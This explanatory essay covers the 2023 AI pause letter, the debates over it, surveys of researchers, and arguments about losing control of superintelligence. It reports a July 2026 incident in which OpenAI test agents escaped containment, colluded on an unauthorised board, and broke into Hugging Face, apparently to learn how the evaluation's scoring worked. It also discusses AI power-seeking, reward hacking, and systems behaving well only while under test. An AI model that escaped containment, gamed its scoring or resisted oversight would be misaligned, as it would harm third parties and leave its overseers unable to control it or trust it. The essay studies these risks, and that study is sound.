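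Kapoor and Narayanan preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical assistant. That approach deals well with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does much less about the cases the campaigners care about, in which a system causes harm before anyone sells it or its owner cannot switch it off. The two camps disagree mainly about how likely such cases are, and therefore whether they are worth regulating for. Narayanan called the letter's questions "nonsense" and "ridiculous", but in a tweet quoted by Techdirt he also described them as "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms.

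### Objections to stopping research

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng objected to the letter because they did not want anyone to slow research down. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. Ng had founded the Google Brain research group and the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 7 April 2023 they held an online conversation about why they thought a six-month pause was a bad idea.

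LeCun was willing to see governments regulate products that reach the public, but not research and development. He also thought the discussion was premature. Because nobody yet knew how to build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argued, nobody could say whether it would be dangerous or how to make it safe, just as nobody could have designed safety features for aircraft before aircraft existed. Ng objected that a pause would delay better models that would help people in education and health care. He saw no realistic way to carry out a moratorium unless governments stepped in, and he thought it would set a terrible precedent if they halted a technology they did not understand.

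LeCun's distinction between research and products works for most technologies, because a laboratory prototype can hurt few people. The campaigners doubt that it works for an AI system that can act through a network while its developers are still testing it. In comparing AI to aircraft, LeCun assumes that engineers can learn from crashes. Rosman's worry about having only one chance is a direct answer to that, but it depends on the claim that an AI failure could be too large to recover from, which LeCun did not accept. Ng is right that six months without new frontier models would have delayed some benefits, though people would have kept all the systems they already had.

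Ng's company returned to the subject in its newsletter in June, after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter in the newsletter, called for a conversation about "realistic risks".

Altman made a narrower complaint, that the letter lacked technical detail. Margaret Mitchell, who disagreed with him about most other things, made a similar one, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI suggested a compute threshold but gave no number, which only partly answered them. Altman did not deny the danger, and weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which committed him to no particular action.

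The choice of GPT-4 as the limit also raised suspicions about motives. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis accepted that FLI had correctly identified several risks but argued that the pause was aimed mainly at OpenAI, and that other companies, many of them employers of signatories, could have kept improving their models until they caught up. He was right that the pause would have applied mainly to OpenAI, and the signatories included Musk and the chief executive of Stability AI, which sold image-generating models. But GPT-4's estimated lead in training compute was too large for a rival to close easily in six months.

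### The objection that it asked for too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long written about the dangers of superintelligence, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He thought the alignment problem might take decades to solve, and expected that anyone who built a sufficiently intelligent system before then would kill everyone. He wanted states to enforce limits on computing power, if necessary by destroying data centres with air strikes.

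If Yudkowsky was right about alignment, the pause would have changed very little, because laboratories would have resumed training with the problem still unsolved. FLI itself conceded that the work would take longer than six months. Koppel gave the MIT students a tactical reply, which was that FLI wanted as many people as possible to sign up to some common ground. Vardi and Perilli would hardly have signed a demand for an indefinite ban backed by air strikes, and without people like them the letter would have looked like the work of a small group that had held these views for years.

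### The Munk Debate

At a public Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark, who had both signed the letter, argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

To carry the motion, Bengio and Tegmark only had to show that the risk was too large to ignore, not that disaster was likely. They argued that machines smarter than people might arrive within years or decades, and could be dangerous either because somebody gave them harmful goals or because they pursued ordinary goals in ways nobody wanted. LeCun replied that engineers would build in objectives that kept the machines under control and would improve them step by step. Mitchell thought the disaster stories were speculation that required a machine intelligent enough to defeat humanity but too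 stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. A three-point shift among ticket buyers is weak evidence of who had the better arguments, and it doesn't measure what researchers think.

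### Who has changed position?

Most of the people who publicly debated the letter still hold the views they held in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor now describe AI as a "normal" technology. According to Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, they challenge the idea that AI is an existential threat, compare it to electricity and object to treating it as "a separate species". LeCun remains a sceptic. Yudkowsky has, if anything, become more emphatic, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

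Hinton's position changed the most. He was working for Google when the 2023 letter came out and did not sign it. He left in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and in 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knew how to estimate it. Bengio signed the 2023 letter and has since hardened his view. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that it was unacceptable to deploy models that could evade human control, and that such models were "on the horizon".

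Musk is the obvious example of a signatory whose conduct changed. In July 2023, less than four months after asking laboratories to pause, he announced his own company to build frontier models.

### What do researchers in general think?

The opinions of famous critics and signatories don't establish what thousands of less visible researchers believe, and both sides have claimed that most researchers agree with them. Tegmark said in 2023 that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He was relying on a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the group surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The most recent results, based on answers given in December 2024, appeared in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report,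 gives its publication date as September 2026.

| Year of answers | Responses | What AI Impacts asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 invited (17%) | The chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%; 48% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 invited | The chance that AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
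| 2024 | 2,052 of 19,874 invited (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | The same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Tegmark's "half" was a fair rounding of the 48% from 2022, but he changed the question. AI Impacts had asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Extinction was only an example of the worst outcome, so a respondent thinking of a permanent dictatorship could also have put 10% there. Even if everyone who took part had answered this question, 48% would be about 350 people, or 8% of those invited.

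The 2024 survey supports a claim much closer to his. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the newer question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive but have no say in their future, so these figures are not for extinction alone.

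The median rose from 5% to 10% within about a year, but the mean rose by only about two points, which suggests a more modest increase in concern. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

#### How far can the surveys be trusted?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take an AI survey in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist. The question behind Tegmark's claim does require that assumption. The newer wording, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction",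 does not, and it leaves respondents free to answer zero, although it still prompts them to think about extinction.

Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made the method look less robust than it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 results, checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about differences between groups, but the check cannot detect people like Dietterich, who decline to take part because of their opinions.

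A comparison with a self-selected group helps a little in judging whether worried researchers were more likely to reply to AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average in 2023. If only worried researchers had replied to AI Impacts, their average would probably have been closer to the attendees', but a milder bias is still possible.

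Respondents' answers are also inconsistent, so their numbers should be treated with caution. In the 2024 survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap between two such similar events. Few people in the sample are likely to work at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. Researchers at those companies do not all agree either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, who were divided on whether AI could improve itself in a runaway process.

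#### Do they want AI to slow down?

Researchers can take extinction seriously and still worry more about other things. When another team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that this share was the same in universities and industry, and that a larger group worried about controlling future systems. The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The priorities of Bender, Gebru and their colleagues were closer to the average researcher's than FLI's were.

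Most researchers surveyed by AI Impacts did not favor a slowdown. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. The survey did not offer a pause as an option, but one probably would not have won a majority, since nearly two-thirds preferred the current pace or a faster one. The survey also found that 72% supported more research on AI safety, which FLI had asked for in 2015.

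Those answers date from December 2024, and opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. This appears to be the Cybernews survey that Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes in more detail. Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October. Almost 40% wanted developers to slow down, so the rest of Sandle's majority presumably wanted them to stop. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

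## Why do the campaigners expect humans to lose control of superintelligence?

By loss of control the campaigners mean a situation in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The case for expecting it appears mainly in two texts. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME a month after the 2023 letter, compared humanity to people who ignore an approaching asteroid. Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* (2025) defines what control would require and argues that nobody could keep it over a superintelligence. Together they make roughly this argument:

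1. Machines can exceed human ability at every cognitive task.
2. Once AI systems can do AI research, they may improve very quickly.
3. A capable system pursuing almost any open-ended goal does better if it has more resources and nobody stops it.
4. Nobody has a method that reliably gives such a system the goals its developers intend.
5. So a superintelligence would probably have goals that conflict with ours and be too capable for us to stop, even if nobody built it to do harm.

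In this argument, a superintelligence would be dangerous because it is competent, not because it is malicious. Tegmark wrote that people drove the West African black rhino to extinction because they had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. The system also wouldn't need to be conscious to have goals, in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target.

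The argument could hold even without rapid self-improvement. If AI improved slowly, people would have more time to notice and correct failures, but they would still face a system more capable than they are. If either the claim about resources or the claim about goals were wrong, however, there would be little reason to expect conflict.

### Can machines exceed human ability?

Tegmark thinks so because he sees intelligence as information processing, and it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon does the processing. He calls the opposite view "carbon chauvinism". He adds that the human brain is nowhere near a physical limit. By the estimate he cites, the laws of physics would let a lump of matter compute about 10³³ times as much as the best hardware of 2023. The estimate covers only what is physically possible, and doesn't show that anyone knows how to build such a computer.

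Progress since then has supported his view. In July 2026 he told Democracy Now!, in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, about a paper he had co-written that put GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 57%. The score depends on how much weight each ability is given, and the remaining 43% may be the hardest part. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly in software, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

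Yann LeCun still thinks the industry is taking the wrong approach, and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His claim is about one type of system, and Tegmark had already answered a version of it in the TIME essay. Tegmark called it naive to assume that the fastest route to superintelligence was to train ever larger language models. He noted that Einstein's brain had learned more physics than GPT-4 from much less data, so better designs must exist.

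If LeCun is right, superintelligence is probably further away, and a ban on it is less urgent. We could also learn less about superintelligence from how today's language models misbehave, because it would work differently. But he would not have shown that people could control it.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* similarly argues that AI companies are "not very close" to a system that could threaten humanity, and that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. But it accepts that companies will have to deal with the threat if they want to build general intelligence. Someone who agrees with all of this could still support a prohibition that takes effect later.

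### Could AI speed up its own development?

The mathematician I. J. Good published the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Tegmark adds that technology has always helped to build its successors, but with people doing part of the work at human speed. As people do less of that work, he argues, the time AI needs to double in power could shrink from years to weeks or hours. A thousandfold improvement, which takes about ten doublings, would take ten weeks at one doubling a week instead of ten years at one a year.

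Whether this happens depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. In a simple model, one unit of progress makes AI better at research and so produces k further units, those produce k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + ... = 1 / (1 − k)

The feedback doubles the original gain when k = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when k = 0.9, but in both cases the process dies out unless people keep adding progress of their own. When k is 1 or more, the process sustains itself. Physicists describe a nuclear chain reaction in much the same way.

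The value of k might stay low because an AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for chips, electricity and the results of long training runs. New ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they don't measure how much faster the work goes.

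Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. So the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, because people still had to choose the problems and often intervene in the longer tasks.

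An outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), found the same weakness. The researchers gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and the agents may soon do better.

Aguirre wrote in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) that a runaway in AI capability had "arguably" already begun. The evidence supports the weaker claim that AI now speeds up AI research and does a fast-growing share of the work. That is still a good reason to watch the feedback closely, because there might be little time to respond once k is clearly above 1.

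### Why would a capable system seek power?

The usual illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more with more steel, electricity and money, and none if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off, although its designers gave it neither goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper led by Yoshua Bengio, concludes that such behaviour is likely to emerge whatever goal a system starts with.

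Tegmark's version of the argument is a little more careful because he limits it to open-ended goals. A system that has to translate one page and then stop gains almost nothing from acquiring resources such as a steelworks. The argument applies much better to agents that pursue goals over long periods, which AI companies are now trying to build.

A system that would find power useful still might not try to seize it. Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* examines what would make a takeover attempt rational. The system would have to choose its plan partly because it expected the plan to lead to takeover, and it would need a realistic chance of success. A system that expects to fail has a reason to cooperate. This is reassuring about moderately capable AI systems but much less so about superintelligence, which would be more likely to succeed. A system's good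 behaviour while it is weak is also poor evidence of how it will behave once it is more capable.

The economist Joshua Gans raises another objection in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, a paperclip-making AI can take over the world only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. It would then face the same control problem people do, since the specialist might take the resources for itself. Under a wide range of conditions, the paperclip maker therefore decides not to switch the specialist on.

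Gans's model assumes that the first AI can neither gain power itself nor control a specialist AI built to do so. An AI that had worked out how to align other AI systems would have no reason not to build the specialist. Gans therefore gives a reason to doubt that takeover is inevitable, but his argument is weakest for the most capable systems.

*What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do* raises a further objection, drawing on evolutionary biology and game theory to question whether an AI that had gained power would use it against human welfare at all. Tegmark's best answer is his rhino example, because an AI could harm people as a side effect of some other project. To rule that out, we would need to know that the system cared about people, or at least needed them.

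### Can developers give it the intended goals?

A system's goals can go wrong in two main ways. The flattering chatbot is a case of goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. If developers train a robot to find the exit in mazes where every exit has a green door, for example, it may learn to look for green doors instead. Nobody can tell which goal it has learned until it enters a maze where the exit door is red.

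A machine clever enough to defeat humanity would probably understand what people meant, as Melanie Mitchell argued at the Munk Debate, but it could still pursue something else, because training determines a system's goals as well as its understanding. A student, for example, can know that an exam is supposed to measure learning and still cheat on it.

One proposed solution is for weaker AI systems that people trust to supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then help to supervise the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tegmark's group at MIT, found in simulated contests that oversight generally became less likely to succeed as the supervised system grew stronger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that limits on human speed, expertise and attention to detail also restrict which systems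 people could control, even in principle.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the campaigners' warnings about goals have already proved partly right. Clark (2025) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, that misalignment and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) were now appearing as ordinary properties of AI systems in use. He found the arguments increasingly hard to rebut. Anthropic competes to build these systems, so he had little commercial reason to say this, although a warning that AI is powerful can also work as advertising.

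None of this shows that the problem cannot be solved. Tegmark claimed only that researchers had so far "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" and needed more time.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

The clearest real-world test of these ideas came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the agents took over several computer clusters, stole data and got into three other organisations.

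METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's own August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. By then a week had passed, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

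Tegmark called the incident a "canary in the coal mine". He accepted that it had not done enormous harm, but saw it as evidence that AI systems now pursue goals in the world instead of just answering questions. He said this on 30 July, before the August reports, and described a single agent that had kept trying for four and a half days. The involvement of hundreds of cooperating agents strengthens his warning. He was still discussing the incident in November on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control* (2026).

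The incident fits two parts of the argument well. Breaking into Hugging Face was useful for the agents' task but wasn't the task itself, as the claim about resources predicts. And if METR is right about the motive, the agents pursued their score in a way OpenAI had not intended. But Tegmark's phrase "goals of their own" slightly overstates the case, since the agents got their objective from an evaluation OpenAI had set.

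There is also a good case that the incident mainly shows poor containment. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so it is not surprising that they did. It failed to isolate them from one another and from the internet, and better security might have prevented both failures. The agents were far short of superintelligence, and people could still act against them.

Both readings can be right. OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and plenty of expertise, yet it failed to contain them and took a week to trace the attack to them. That should lower confidence that companies will contain more capable systems in practice. It does not show that good containment is impossible, and it provides very little evidence about whether any containment would hold a superintelligence.

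### Would superintelligence give its owners power?

Aguirre argues that advanced AI would make companies and governments less powerful, though they want it partly because they expect the opposite. A tool gives power to the person who uses it, but he expects AI to absorb power from its owners as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous.

He starts from a definition of control. In *Control Inversion*, people have meaningful control over a system only if they can do five things:

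- understand what it is doing
- change its goals
- set limits on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency.

Aguirre gives three reasons why nobody could control a superintelligence. If its goals differed from ours, people would be trying to control an opponent that is faster and better at strategy than they are. Even if its goals matched ours, it would think too quickly and in too much depth for people to follow. And in practice, competition pushes companies to hand over decisions to AI and neglect safeguards.

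He illustrates the difference in speed with a chief executive who lives 50 times more slowly than the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff experience 400 hours, or ten working weeks. They cannot wait that long for a decision, so, as Clark retells the story, they develop well-meaning ways to work around the boss and give themselves more and more authority. Eventually the company runs itself, though the executive still has the title and the office. Clark found this "quite persuasive".

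Aguirre thinks humans could lose control of a superintelligence even if alignment were solved. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he distinguished AI that is safe from AI that is under control by comparing it to parents. Good parents keep a small child safe, but the child does not control them. In *Keep the Future Human*, he wrote that a superintelligence might treat people well or badly, but either way the future would belong to it.

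The story leaves out some of the executive's options. Before going to sleep, he could forbid certain actions outright and appoint deputies who live at the company's speed to enforce the rules. People already control many fast processes by setting limits beforehand instead of approving each step. But AI deputies would have to be trustworthy, which brings back the unsolved problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

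AI also might not absorb its owners' power straight away. Aguirre himself warns that a handful of companies might use superhuman AI to gain power over nearly everyone else, which they could do only if it served them for a while. This is consistent with his warning that AI would absorb power, because the companies could first gain power over other people and then lose it to their AI. But a company that expects to stop before losing control would still want to go ahead, so Aguirre's argument depends on showing that it couldn't stop in time.

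### The Compton constant

Before AI companies build a superintelligence, Tegmark wants them to calculate the probability that people would lose control of it. He and his MIT colleagues call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project.

During the project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion could set off runaway fusion in the atmosphere and destroy life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to discuss it with Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later worked through the physics and found no danger, even assuming very high temperatures. Their report stayed secret until 1973.

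The famous probability comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, she reported that he approved the first bomb test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a later version as three in a million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 33,000, which is about ninety times Buck's figure.

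Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected all such numbers. He wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". If he was right, the physicists set a better example than Tegmark's group suggests, because they used well-understood physics to rule out the risk rather than accepting a small one. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do.

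Engels and colleagues propose to calculate the constant from a chain of AI overseers. Every link has to hold, so the probability of keeping control is the product of the probabilities for each link. With three links that each hold 90% of the time, it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which gives a Compton constant of 27%. If people have to repeat the process at regular intervals τ, and p is the chance of failure each time, the probability of still being in control after time t is

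P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

This gives a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to 50%. At a 10% risk every year, the half-life is about six and a half years, and at 1% it is about 69 years. So a risk that seems tolerable once may be intolerable if developers keep taking it. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each time and that one success doesn't make the next more likely.

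Putting a believable number into these formulas is much harder. Engels and colleagues used simplified games in which they told language models to deceive, and they acknowledge that mistakes at one stage could affect the others in ways their method misses. Nobody can run the test on a superintelligence, because none exists. If one existed, it might behave well during the test because it did not yet expect to win, a reason Carlsmith's analysis suggests.

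Experts' guesses vary widely. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the probability at 10% to 20%, while LeCun thought it negligible and Geoffrey Hinton thought loss of control was the most likely outcome. These are opinions, like the answers in the researcher surveys, and averaging them would not produce a calculated probability.

A published estimate could still be useful, because a company would have to reveal its assumptions and others could challenge them. It would also allow a rough comparison with other industries. The United States aims to keep the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor below one in 10,000 per year. A company that believed Amodei's lower figure would be taking a risk a thousand times as large, with far more at stake.

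### Tool AI and provable safety

Aguirre's alternative to superintelligence is tool AI. In *Keep the Future Human* he describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system can have one or two of these and remain a tool. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better at it than any biologist, but it does nothing else and takes no action. A self-driving car acts without a human driver, but it only drives. Aguirre would also require people's ability to control each tool to match its power.

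He expects such tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, but he is open to building more independent systems later, if humanity as a whole decides to and knows how to do it safely.

Keeping AI a tool may be difficult, because a chatbot that waits for instructions becomes an agent when somebody connects it to other software and tells it to keep working by itself. Developers have strong commercial reasons to do this, since an assistant that needs constant supervision saves less labour. A rule that protected tool AI would therefore have to cover how people use a model as well as how they train it.

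Tool AI would also leave some serious dangers in place. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers and the dangerous technologies it makes easier to create, whether or not it goes rogue. A narrow tool could confer some of that power too. FLI's 2023 example, the drug-design model that could generate biochemical weapons, was neither general nor autonomous. Nielsen also worries that much alignment work helps speed up progress towards these dangerous capabilities.

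Tegmark proposes using mathematical proof to control systems more powerful than tools. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who was among the first to argue that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves.

Their plan relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Similarly, an untrusted AI could produce a very long proof that a program is safe, and a simple, reliable checker could confirm each step. This works however intelligent the AI is, because no AI can make a false theorem true.

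People would first write an exact specification of what a program must and must not do, with AI helping them to find gaps. AI would then write the program together with a proof that it meets the specification, a combination known as proof-carrying code. Computer chips would check each proof and run only programs with a valid one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this to other machines, so that a DNA synthesiser, for example, would make nothing without a proof of safety.

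They expect that a neural network would first learn a skill, and researchers would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The finished programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Tegmark's research on mechanistic interpretability is connected to his campaigning because it would have to make this extraction possible.

The hardest part is writing the specification. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knows how to write "don't drive humanity extinct" in mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that this is complex and propose starting with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone from entering a computer without valid credentials. Proving that programs meet those requirements would be valuable, and might have helped at Hugging Face. But a proof also relies on a mathematical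 model of the world, and a superintelligence might find a way to cause harm through something the model left out.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones, and that no definition of control is both safe and desirable. Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. But this reply applies only to behaviour that people manage to specify and enforce, and Yampolskiy's doubts are about all other behaviour.

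The amount of work is another obstacle to formal verification. Engineers have proved that a whole operating-system kernel, seL4, is correct, but Tegmark and Omohundro say the proof took "gargantuan effort", and they are counting on AI to do such work quickly and at scale. Aguirre accepts in *Control Inversion* that formally verified systems might in theory lead to a superintelligence that people could control, but he thinks developers would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to get there.

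## Is the race to superintelligence a "suicide race"?

People who oppose a pause often argue that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will build superintelligence first. Max Tegmark replies that nobody can win such a race. He calls it a suicide race because he thinks the first to build superintelligence would lose control of it, harming themselves and everyone else. If he is right, a country that races harms itself, and stopping would not help its rival. Whether this holds depends on how likely the winner is to lose control and on what each country expects the other to do.

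### Where the phrase comes from

Tegmark used the phrase in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, recorded a few hours before FLI published the 2023 letter. According to *Summary*, a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that a rush to build unsafe AI "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". He thought countries could slow down if public pressure made them all realise that an out-of-control model is bad for everyone.

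Four weeks later, in his TIME essay, Tegmark used the phrase to answer the loudest objection he heard, "But China!" He called the race to superintelligence "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" He also argued that six months would not change who won, and that losing control to "alien digital minds" should frighten people more than losing it to Chinese ones.

By November 2024 he had dropped the "probably". Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, a report on his appearance at a technology conference in Lisbon, quotes him as saying that "whoever gets AGI first is going to lose control to this future machine species". This claim is harder to defend than the earlier one because it is unqualified and applies to AGI, which only has to match capable humans, rather than to superintelligence.

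He had been more careful in the Fridman interview. According to a transcript of one clip, he was "very confident" that company heads would lose control of an AGI if they built it very soon and as a "big black box that we don't understand", like today's language models. He thought people could solve the problem with more time. On this view, the race is suicidal because of how companies now build AI, and that might change if they learned to build it differently.

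### Why the companies keep going

Tegmark blames "Moloch" rather than the heads of the companies, who he believes have the best intentions. In the Bible, Moloch is a god to whom people sacrificed their children. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", which the Lex Fridman Podcast page for the episode lists as the source, uses the name for competition that leaves everybody worse off even though no competitor wants that result.

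His example was social media. A company that made its algorithm less manipulative would hold people's attention for less time and lose advertising revenue to its rivals, so no company could afford to make the change. He said commercial pressure was likewise making AI companies go faster than they were comfortable with. In September 2023 he told The Guardian that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from pausing.

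Some evidence supports this account. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed him. They would have had little reason to do so if they wanted to go as fast as possible. Critics, however, suspect that leading companies want government intervention to protect their profits.

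A company in this trap should welcome a law that also binds its rivals. Yet *A Race to Extinction*, a 2023 essay in Harvard International Review, reports that Altman and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned Congress that regulation would slow American companies to China's benefit. If they were right, only the American and Chinese governments together could end the trap, because American companies bound by a national law would still have Chinese competitors.

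### Why governments might stop

Tegmark's claim about governments is different. In Lisbon he said that the Chinese government had no incentive to join the race: "They like their power." It would not let a Chinese company build something that took that power away, and the US government would feel the same about American companies. He predicted that each government would independently set national safety standards, as both had done for medicines and aircraft. Then, worried about countries such as North Korea, they would push the rest of the world into a treaty banning AGI until somebody had solved the control problem.

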